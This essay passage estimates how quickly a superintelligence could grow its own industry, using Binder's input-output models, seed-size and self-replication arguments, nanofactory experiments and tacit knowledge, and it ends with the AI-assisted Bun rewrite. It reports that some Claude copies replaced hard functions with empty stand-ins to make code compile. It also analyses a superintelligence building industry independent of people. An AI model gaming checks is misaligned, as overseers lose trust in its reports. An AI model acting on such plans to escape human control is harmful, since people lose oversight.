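Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work and that production methods otherwise stay as they are. He then calculates how fast factories and machines could produce more factories and machines.

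Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking takes ore, coal and electricity, machine-building takes steel, and a new factory takes concrete and machinery. He covers 398 sectors and adds figures for how much equipment each one needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

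An economy with a single product shows the idea. Suppose that producing a dollar's worth of machines a year uses up 50 cents' worth of materials. It also requires a dollar's worth of existing machines, and 10 cents' worth of these wear out during the year. That leaves 40 cents for new machines, so the economy grows by 40% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. With many sectors, the same accounts have to balance for every product:

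*x* = *Mx* + *Wx* + *gCx*

Here *x* lists the output of each sector, *Mx* is the materials the sectors use up, *Wx* is the replacements for worn-out equipment, *Cx* is the equipment the sectors need, and *g* is the growth rate. Only one mix of sectors reaches the highest possible *g*.

The table gives Binder's results for plants that run around the clock but still stop for maintenance. Each row also includes the costs in the rows above it.

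| Cost that Binder adds | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Waiting for construction and deliveries | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference to the doubling time because they pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and earn back its price in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years. Similar calculations for most other rich countries give doubling times between one and two years, so the result isn't peculiar to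 American data.

Raw materials would limit long-run growth more than they would limit a seed catching up with existing industry. Binder thinks there is too little oil to build much more than one extra copy of today's capital stock. He estimates a doubling time of about a year and a half if solar panels and batteries supplied the energy instead. Copper would also get harder to mine, though aluminium could replace it in most wiring. But a seed that matched existing industry would only double the total, so it would meet these limits near the end of its growth, if at all.

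Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider how a fixed supply of natural resources would slow growth driven by self-replicating machines. Natural resources now account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, doubling the machines would raise output by about 93%. After ten doublings, each machine would produce roughly 30% less than at the start, so the fixed supply would slow growth, but only mildly over the range that matters here.

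A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, since Binder works out what would follow from full automation without estimating how likely it is. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he responds to the worry that some jobs may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers. This would help a superintelligence only if people still worked for it.

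A bigger problem for small seeds is that Binder assumes an economy half the size makes half as much of everything. This is a reasonable approximation for a large country, but nobody can build a millionth of a chip plant, and $34 million would not buy a whole one. A seed that small would have to use other methods, which might be slower, or buy what it couldn't make.

### Why today's economy could not switch at once

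Existing industry is also less useful for fast growth than its size suggests, because much of it makes the wrong things. Machinery is 1.1% of American output, but it would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Today's economy therefore makes as much machinery as a fast-growing one about a sixteenth of its size. By that rough measure, it would save a superintelligence four fewer doublings than the simple formula implies.

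In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how quickly the economy could change over if people kept consuming as much as they do now. He uses energy production as the best single measure of progress, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital. Even if everyone reinvested as much as possible, energy production could not double in the first two years. With realistic delays, the first doubling would take about four years and the next about two more.

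Binder also tests whether demolishing existing buildings and machines for parts would help, and finds that it would save a few months at most. Much of the capital stock is housing, offices and shops, which are of little use for building factories, and most of the rest is already making things people need. A builder who didn't care about preserving people's present standard of living could free more of it, so this result is less secure for a superintelligence than for a government. Still, it suggests that existing industry is much more useful running than as scrap.

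His simplest model is the most useful for comparing the three positions. Outside investors put a fixed share of the economy's output into an automated industry, which also reinvests everything it makes. Let *K* be that industry's capital, *g* its own growth rate, *Y* the existing economy's yearly output and *s* the share invested. Its capital then grows each year by

*gK* + *sY*

If each unit of yearly output takes *c* units of capital, the new industry matches the existing economy after

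*t* = ln(1 + *gc*/*s*) / *g*

Binder estimates that a superintelligence would take about five years to build up its own industry with 13% of output invested each year, roughly what Americans now put into physical capital, and about twelve years with a tenth of 1%. A tenth of 1% of US output is roughly $30 billion a year, which a successful AI company could spend. A superintelligence could therefore build up its own industry within a couple of decades on a small fraction of existing output, but drawing on most of the country's investment would save about seven years.

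### Cheap machines that soon wear out

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that a fast-growing economy would keep using today's methods. One of the biggest changes he expects is a shift to cheap, disposable equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. The machine is a negligible part of that economy for almost all of its working life, so there is little point in paying extra for durability.

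Suppose one machine costs 100 and loses 5% of its capacity a year, while another does the same work but costs 50 and loses 30%. When money earns 5% a year elsewhere, the capital charge from the scrapping rule is 10 a year for the durable machine and 17.50 for the flimsy one. If the economy doubles every year, money earns about 69%, and the charge rises to 74 for the durable machine and 49.50 for the flimsy one.

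Most of today's factories are sturdier than a superintelligence in a hurry would build. But other people have already paid for the extra sturdiness, so that is no reason for it not to use them.

Binder also thinks a fast-growing economy would revive some old methods. In his example, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty workers where a 2017 mill employs five, but the older mill needs much less machinery per tonne of steel. Robots would make labour cheap, so the old mill would be the better choice. For goods he can compare across decades, he has the model use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. This, together with shorter-lived equipment, better management and the removal of things that only human workers need, reduces his estimated doubling time to four to eight months. He warns that several of these gains are uncertain. If he is right, a new industry might do better by building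 new machines to quite old designs.

Better machines help less when installing them takes time. Suppose a set of machines can produce new machines of equal value in a year, but each new one takes six months to install. The industry then doubles about once a year. If the machines become ten times as productive, it still takes about three months to double, compared with 25 days if there were no installation delay. A brilliant designer would therefore have to shorten installation as well as improve the machines.

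Carl Feynman, the engineer who proposed a small self-copying workshop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), thinks Binder's estimate is still too slow. In a reply to Part 3, he argues that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller, which gives him a doubling time of about five weeks. The tiny industry would grow first, then build full-sized machines. Feynman admits that ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on the spread of heat don't follow this rule, and his calculation is much cruder than Binder's.

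Binder estimates that energy production alone could double even faster, in ten days to a month. He imagines a system of solar panels, cables and batteries designed to last only a year, using some technologies that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The system could generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. But he notes that chips, robots and vehicles need longer supply chains, which might slow the rest of industry. Doubling in weeks therefore looks physically possible for energy production, but nobody has shown that industry as a whole could grow that fast.

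### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach similar figures in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a "rough research note". They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then run factories full of robots, and eventually use nanotechnology.

For the first stage, they estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They allow a factor of two for making each worker more productive, three for running firms better, and two for moving people from office work into manual work. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, so if new industry doubled every year, using people this way would save about three years.

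Some readers think the tenfold estimate is too low because the best workers are so much better than the average. Others think it is too high, pointing out that most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so their number could hardly double. Existing equipment would also limit the gain, since Binder's figures suggest that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of its machines. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore require more machines, or much better ones, and so would take longer than training the workers.

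Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for robot factories. They first compare the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. Output is about half that value, which suggests doubling in two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They assume that a $100,000 robot could do six times as much work as a manual worker earning $40,000 a year, because it would work day and night and more productively, so it would earn back its price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would have to build new factories quickly, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this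 method. One line of their appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", which doesn't match their other figures.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are more like versions of one calculation than independent results. Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the first method, and both estimates use data from the same US government agency.

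Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be much faster, because in many industries costs fall as firms gain experience. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all 20 about six years. All 20 would take two years if the growth rate doubled after each one, and a little over nine if it doubled after every five.

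This acceleration might not help a small seed much. Firms learn from everything an industry has ever made, and a seed's first few doublings would add almost nothing to the world's experience making motors or steel. A superintelligence would have to find improvements another way, or use a new kind of machine that nobody had much experience making.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. One reader replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design, so machines could be faster still. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to produce steel or computer chips. They show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly in the right surroundings, but they are weaker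 evidence that an industry could do so if it had to make everything from ore.

### What a seed would have to import

An industry can grow quickly without making everything it needs, as long as somebody keeps sending it the missing parts. If it can make a share *q* of its own mass, each imported kilogram lets it build

1 / (1 − *q*) kilograms

of new machinery, counting the imported kilogram itself. At 90% closure, one imported kilogram is enough for 10 kg of machinery. At 99% it is enough for 100 kg.

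Imports have to grow along with the industry. A 1,000-tonne seed that doubled 20 times would weigh about a billion tonnes, and even at 99% closure it would have needed about 10 million tonnes of imported parts. If its supplier could send only a fixed amount each year, the industry's growth would eventually slow from exponential to linear.

Measuring closure by mass can also hide how much of a system's cost comes from imported parts. Feynman's proposed workshop is a metal shed about a metre across that weighs about 50 kg and is full of robot arms and machine tools. Engineers call the few parts that such a system cannot make "vitamins", and a reader of Feynman's essay pointed out that these are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. Suppose 100 kg of machinery contains 99 kg of parts it made itself, costing $2 a kilogram, and 1 kg of imported chips costing $1,000. The system is 99% closed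 by mass, but about five-sixths of its cost goes to outside suppliers.

In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a self-copying factory for the Moon. A seed of about 100 tonnes would land there and build a copy of itself in a year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into materials. Other machines would cast parts from metal and molten rock, then assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The design included a unit for making chips, but the study's members thought it might be more practical to send chips from Earth. If the seed and every copy each made one copy a year, they would together weigh about 100,000 tonnes after ten years.

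That growth rate is close to Binder's, although the study started from an engineering design and he used national accounts. Building on Earth would be easier in several ways because air, water and spare parts are nearby. But nobody has built the lunar factory, and whether thousands of machines would keep one another working is the hardest thing to establish on paper. The study is good evidence that a seed might weigh far less than existing industry, but it only weakly supports the claim that 100 tonnes would be enough.

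### How small the seed could be

An extreme version of this question, debated online, is whether an AI about as clever as von Neumann could rebuild industry if all other industry had stopped. The AI would have one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It would also have plenty of existing knowledge and abandoned machines all around it, but no suppliers or workers.

People who think a superintelligence could manage without existing industry say its robots would begin by salvaging. Every working chip they found could run another copy of the AI, and they could build more robots from car parts. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the robots keep them cool and free of dust. Crude robots without fingers, which cost about $20,000, can already do simple household jobs. On this view, the number of robots would double repeatedly, long before they had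 to make a new chip.

One sceptic replied that the electricity grid would fail within days and other equipment would break down within weeks or months. He estimated that AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots without human industry, arguing that accessible resources would be scarcer and the AIs would have little computing power. He had overlooked that the solar panels didn't need the grid. When reminded of this, he agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

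He gave no calculation for the 300 to 3,000 years, but the delay formula gives a rough idea of the growth rates they imply. Two robots at $30,000 each are worth less than a five-hundred-millionth of the American capital stock, so they would have to double about 29 times to match it. That would mean doubling about every ten years to get there in 300 years, or about once a century to get there in 3,000.

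Growth that slow might not be possible at all, because of wear. *Self replication changes*, an essay on how self-copying machines would alter engineering, explains that growth depends both on how long a machine takes to copy itself and on how long it lasts. If each robot takes *T* years to build another and fails on average after *F* years, their number grows at a rate of roughly

1/*T* − 1/*F*

Robots that last five years but need ten to make a copy will die out. The AI could extend their lives with repairs and salvaged parts, but not for centuries unless it learned to make new parts. So a tiny seed would probably either grow much faster than the sceptic expected or fail.

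Another participant in the debate suspected that each generation of improvised robots would also be less reliable and less precise than the one before. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a similar worry from von Neumann, who remarked that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it stamps out, so productive power seems to be "degenerative". He thought that this need not happen once a system was complicated enough. Precision can also increase, as when machinists make very flat metal plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn. But this takes skill and measurement, and two improvised robots might wear out before they managed it. With a thousand robots, the AI would be nine doublings further ahead and could survive many more accidents.

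Chips are probably the hardest thing to replace. Those who favour a small seed point out that engineers chose ASML's extreme-ultraviolet method because it is cheap at a huge scale. An electron beam can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment. It is so slow that nobody would use it to make chips for the world's phones, but an AI could fill warehouses with millions of these machines. The AI would still need very pure silicon, many chemicals and all the other steps of chipmaking.

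Simpler methods make the seed smaller but slow its growth. Halving the seed adds one doubling to the delay, while a method that needs twice as much machinery for the same output could nearly double the time every doubling takes. An AI would therefore want to use the simple method only until it had the resources for a better one.

Salvaged chips could postpone the need to make new ones for a long time, depending on how many each robot needs. Suppose the AI could collect 100 million working chips. If each robot needed one, two robots could double in number 25 times before the chips ran out. If each needed 10,000, as some people expect, they could double only 12 times, and the AI would have to start making chips when it had only about 10,000 robots. If the robots doubled every year, the AI would have between 12 and 25 years to learn how.

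## Whether thinking can replace experiments and practical know-how

An AI that ran on salvaged chips would have to learn chipmaking before those chips wore out. It could learn partly by thinking and partly by experimenting, as human engineers do. Experiments require laboratories and plants, and people own the existing ones. A superintelligence would need few of these facilities if it could predict most results. Otherwise, it would have to use people's facilities for a long time or spend that time building its own.

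Suppose a new machine takes 200 rounds of design and testing to get right, and each round takes a week of thought and a week of tests. The project takes nearly eight years. If the thinking takes no time, the project still takes nearly four. But if the designer also predicts well enough to need only 20 rounds, the project takes 20 weeks. A superintelligence would therefore gain more from needing fewer tests than from thinking faster between them.

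A superintelligence could also run many tests at once, but it would need many laboratories, and at first only human ones would be available. Slow experiments are therefore a reason for it to use existing facilities more.

### How much a calculation can predict

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that a shortage of intelligence isn't what limits economic growth. Growth depends on building real objects, and designers have always had to try an idea, watch it fail and change it. He says "no amount of superintelligence" will be enough to simulate how material things behave in the real world. He thinks software has misled people about this, because a software company can grow quickly without manufacturing untested devices.

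Fukuyama appeals to the experience of builders and tinkerers, but physics also gives his claim some support. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of *n* particles that each have two possible states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer could store that many, whatever program it ran, although a quantum computer might avoid the problem in some cases.

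Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons rather than following each one. The computation it requires typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a thousand times as much computing power lets a chemist study a molecule only ten times as large.

Fukuyama is therefore right that nobody will simulate the material world completely. But a designer only has to predict what matters to the design, accurately enough to choose between options. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum essay about nanotechnology, gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Many scientists had thought the problem was one of the hardest in biology, and it turned out to be much easier than they expected.

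AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are good evidence that thinking can replace experiments, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. A superintelligence would inherit those results without needing the laboratories that produced them. It would have much less data on a new material or a new kind of machine, because nobody would have measured it.

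American nuclear weapons laboratories have also had to replace tests with calculation. After full nuclear tests ended, the laboratories simulated them on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and had results from about a thousand earlier tests to check their programs against. They also continued with small underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that, according to senior managers, confidence in the weapons still ultimately rests on expert judgment.

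The number of tests a superintelligence would need depends heavily on how good its theories were. Suppose exactly one of a million designs works. If each test shows only whether one design works, finding the right one takes about 500,000 tests on average. If the designer understands the designs well enough to choose tests that each rule out half of those remaining, 20 tests are enough. Thinking alone can't reduce the number much below 20 if each test can only pass or fail and existing data doesn't favor any design. Instruments that record more detail could reduce it further.

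### Molecular manufacturing as a test case

Yudkowsky's self-supplying factory would depend on molecular manufacturing, and people disagree about how much of that technology a superintelligence could work out by calculation. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide until they react. Drexler's factory would instead use mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot and the mechanical force causes the reaction.

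One of the main difficulties in placing atoms is releasing them. A tool that holds atoms by a chemical bond has to break that bond without breaking the new one that holds them in place.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and another nanotechnology researcher, Ralph Merkle, started a project to build a nanofactory. They hoped to have many tools assembling molecules in parallel by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. In 2023, a computational physicist reviewed the project and found that all its listed publications were theory or computer simulation. In one simulation, a germanium tool failed to deposit its pair of carbon atoms four times out of five, but it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation.

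The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. Diamond's hardness made it difficult to restore the microscope's tip once it lost its shape. The team had more success with silicon, on which it made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told the reviewer that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. The reviewer guessed that nanofactories, if they were possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, and noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected them by 2010.

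Experimenters have made considerable progress since then. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation, now CBN Nano Technologies, in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the company's main papers. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a microscope in which single molecules on a surface act as the tools and the flat end of a silicon probe above them is the building site. It also lists the obstacles to building this way, such as making clean probes and bringing several molecules to the same spot in turn.

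Five months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported placing nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and joining pairs into chains of four atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They worked at four degrees above absolute zero. In 351 counted attempts at four different steps, their success rates ranged from 84% to 97%.

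The reviewer was therefore too pessimistic about the first step, at least on silicon, but a factory is still very far off. The chance of getting all four steps right is about 70%. If each step in a longer sequence worked 93% of the time, a hundred in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. A builder could assemble small units and throw away the faulty ones, as Simon's watchmaker Hora would, or correct mistakes along the way. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports an early form of correction, the removal of a stray silicon atom from the surface.

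Speed is an even bigger problem. A tool that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second would take about 800 million years to place a microgram. Making anything useful would require an enormous number of tools working at once, and nobody has shown that such tools can make more tools.

The tool leaves its carbon on the surface only if the carbon's bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the surface. The researchers calculated that these bonds differ in strength by only about 1%, too little to predict reliably which will break first. Blue and colleagues found that the tool left its carbon on bare silicon in 107 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues used the same tool on silicon covered with hydrogen everywhere except at the chosen sites, and it placed the carbon correctly in 184 of 197 attempts.

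Theory predicted results much better when the calculated difference was larger. Blue and colleagues expected that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would give it a firmer grip, so that it would pull silicon off the surface more often. The new tool pulled silicon off in all 163 attempts. A superintelligence could therefore choose designs whose behaviour was easy to predict, even if others might work better. It would then need fewer tests, even without a perfect simulation.

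### Whether a superintelligence could close the gap

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that objections to one nanofactory design tell us little about the others, because so many designs are possible. Living things use only a small part of the range of materials and structures that chemistry allows, so the essay's author, who admits to knowing little physics, is inclined to expect that something much better than biology is possible. That is reasonable, but more possible designs also means more to search through, and a superintelligence without a good theory might need a great many experiments to find one that works.

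The essay suggests that a superintelligence could use biology if Drexler's machines turned out to be impossible. It describes organisms engineered to inherit the ability to set up a chip factory. A commenter suggests that an AI could grow engineered animals and control them remotely. One advantage of biology is that it already works. But no known animal does anything like building a chip factory, and another commenter sees no obvious way for organisms to make computer chips.

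Soft materials would have their own problems. Drexler wanted stiff parts because they would stay where the builder put them. In a cell, molecules drift, reactions succeed only some of the time, and other molecules constantly repair or recycle the results. Designing a whole system that works this way might be as hard as solving the problems with stiff parts.

A superintelligence might also not have enough computing power at first to design either kind of factory. It would then depend on the existing computer industry until it had more computers, which could take years to build.

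The reviewer and a reader debated whether a million superintelligences could invent a nanofactory in a few years. The reader guessed there was a 50% chance of some very powerful version, but only about a 5% chance of one made of diamond-like material. The reviewer doubted the superintelligences could do it so quickly, and questioned whether so many would exist or cooperate.

The reader suggested spreading the probability over many possible amounts of research. For example, there might be a 5% chance that ten times as much research as people have done would be enough. If it wasn't, there might be another 5% chance for each further factor of ten. The chance of success after *n* factors of ten is then

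1 − 0.95ⁿ

A thousand times as much research would give a 14% chance, and a million times as much would give 26%. The percentages are only illustrative, but the calculation shows why it matters which kind of research is scarce. A million copies of an AI could do a million times as much thinking, but they would need a million times as much laboratory capacity to do a million times as many experiments.

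The reviewer expected experiments to limit progress, because people in laboratories work at human speed and building an automated laboratory would be a big project. The reader replied that people could do the physical work for the AI, and that an automated laboratory might take only a year or two. Even on this optimistic view, a superintelligence would begin with human workers and equipment.

### An enzyme found in a database

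A recent biology result shows how much an AI can get from existing data, and how much may still require laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first finding from the company's new biology group. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

About 950 agents running on Anthropic's Claude model searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that, in some viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short DNA repeats sits beside two genes, one for the enzyme and one for a mystery protein. Earlier studies had identified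 the enzyme, but Claude seems to have been the first to recognise these other features, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

The search itself required no new experiments, but it relied on public databases, which exist because people collected organisms and sequenced their DNA. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They made the system and confirmed that it produces short pieces of RNA, as Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

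Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that the team had studied the system and related molecules for four years and used Claude regularly for three, without publishing its findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biology team had no access to them.

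If Claude drew on the Copenhagen work, the case is mainly an example of an AI reusing what people had already found. If it didn't, it took a day of searching to find a system that specialists had been studying for years. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't be equivalent to four years of laboratory work, because finding a system is much less than learning how it behaves. Either way, the AI saved time in choosing what to test. Learning what the system does may still take many more experiments.

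### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even a superintelligence that had read every scientific paper would lack some of what engineers know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy without meeting. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent some of what had been lost.

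MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the hard part of building an atomic bomb to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

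This history gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence could go straight from theory to a working factory, but it also shows that people can manage without inherited know-how. Nobody at Los Alamos had designed a nuclear weapon before, yet the laboratory tested one a little over two years after it opened. It had the support of US industry, and a superintelligence might also need a lot of equipment to learn that quickly.

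In chipmaking, for example, Intel's policy was to make all its factories identical. If its engineers had known exactly which details affected the chips, they could have copied only those. Copying everything let them transfer a working process without having to explain fully why it worked.

How much tacit knowledge an AI could recover depends partly on why nobody has written it down. Sometimes nobody has asked the people who have it. A technician might know that a pump sounds different the day before it fails, and an AI that talked to every worker in a plant could collect thousands of observations like this. Some workers would keep their best tricks to themselves, and some observations would be wrong, but the AI could check them against the plant's repair records.

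Sensors could also reveal patterns that no worker had noticed. But Intel's policy would make this harder, because records from identical plants contain little information about what happens when something changes. To find out, a superintelligence would have to make changes in a running plant, which would spoil some chips.

Manual skills are probably the hardest to recover from records. The superintelligence Kokotajlo describes would guide construction workers through their phones, and the phone cameras could also record how skilled people do their jobs. But a video doesn't show how hard someone is pressing on a tool. A robot might need extra sensors and a lot of practice on real machines before it could do the same work.

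People could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons as designers retire and die, because the designers' knowledge is hard to put into words. A robot's skill might be just as hard to describe, but if one robot trained with Intel's staff in Oregon, the AI could copy that robot's skill to all the others.

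## What present AI systems and designers do

Nobody can yet watch a superintelligence choose whether to learn from Intel's staff or do without them. But people and AI systems often choose whether to replace something that works or build on it. Programmers have argued about that choice for decades, and AI now does much of the programming.

### A program rewritten in eleven days

Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in about a year, mostly in the language Zig, and people now download Bun more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that many of Bun's crashes came from memory mistakes, such as using memory after the program had released it. Zig leaves programmers to avoid these mistakes themselves, while the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of them.

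Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust by hand, and couldn't have improved Bun in the meantime. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, which ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at once. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in making the model look good, but he lists many things that went wrong. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is good evidence that the new version is in use, though not of how Sumner made it.

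The old program was the specification for the new one. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote a translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. They make more than a million checks, and Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any.

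Two minutes into the full run, the copies began undoing one another's unsaved work. When Sumner later asked them to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions and rarely corrected the code himself. Even after every test passed, the new version had 19 known bugs that the old one didn't. Most came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

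Sumner therefore discarded the old language, Zig, but kept the design, the tests and several large components written in C and C++, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. He had started Bun in much the same way in 2021, by translating part of an existing tool into Zig line by line, without AI.

The 11 days cover only the time until the new code passed the tests and replaced the old code in the main project. Claude Code began using it just over six weeks after the work started. In July, after 11 rounds of security review, the new code was still publicly available only as a test version.

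### Whether cheap labour has overturned the old advice

Sumner himself writes that "historically, rewrites are a terrible idea". The classic warning against them is software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). His main example is Netscape, which released nothing major for almost three years while it rewrote its web browser from scratch, and its market share collapsed.

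Spolsky thinks programmers, like architects, want to bulldoze the site and build something grand. They believe the old code is a mess, but he says this is mostly because code is harder to read than to write. The ugly parts are often bug fixes, which programmers lose when they start again. One fix might deal with a user who pulls out a floppy disk while the program is reading it, a problem that took weeks of real use to discover.

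In a reply to Spolsky, Landley (2007) separates this argument into two parts. Old code contains knowledge recorded nowhere else, and the delay would do a company too much harm. AI has greatly reduced the delay, in Bun's case from a year to 11 days, a speed-up of more than thirty times. The cost probably fell by less. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, while three engineers at, say, $250,000 a year each would have cost $750,000. By the scrapping rule, Bun became worth replacing because the cost of building a new version had fallen so far.

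The Bun rewrite is much weaker evidence against Spolsky's point about knowledge, because Sumner kept that knowledge. Claude worked from the old files, which included past repairs, and the tests recorded many of the problems people had already found. AI may have made this kind of reuse easier, since an AI doesn't get tired of reading. Claude processed more than a hundred times as much text as it wrote, although most of that was text it had already processed.

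A harder test would be for AI to write a program of Bun's size from a description alone, without the old code or its tests, and for the new program to work as well as the original for millions of users. Success would show that the old code contained little that a capable programmer couldn't work out again.

Bun's rewrite also avoided Netscape's worst problem, which was having nothing new to sell. Spolsky mentions that Microsoft once tried to rewrite Word and failed, but lost only money because it had kept working on the old version. Bun's users likewise kept using the Zig version while Claude wrote the new one. This is easy in software, where keeping the old version costs almost nothing. A superintelligence that replaced a chip plant would have to pay for two plants for a while, or lose production.

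Translating the program into another language improved it. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. But the new version ran only 2 to 5% faster, as one might expect of a translation that kept the old design.

### Agents that write what they could have borrowed

Sumner told Claude to stay close to the old code. AI agents with more freedom often write new code even when suitable code already exists. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave four AI models 75 programming projects, each with two different sets of tools. Each project extended an established Python library in five steps. For every step, the researchers had a reference solution that used functions from the library and, after the first step, from earlier steps. They checked how many of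 those functions the agents used.

The agents read about 84% of the relevant library functions at the first step but only 35% at the fifth. They read nearly all of their own relevant earlier code at every step, but the share they reused fell from 84% at the second step to 69% at the fifth. By the end, about half of the projects contained a rewritten version of something that already existed. The share of tests passed hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have missed the duplication.

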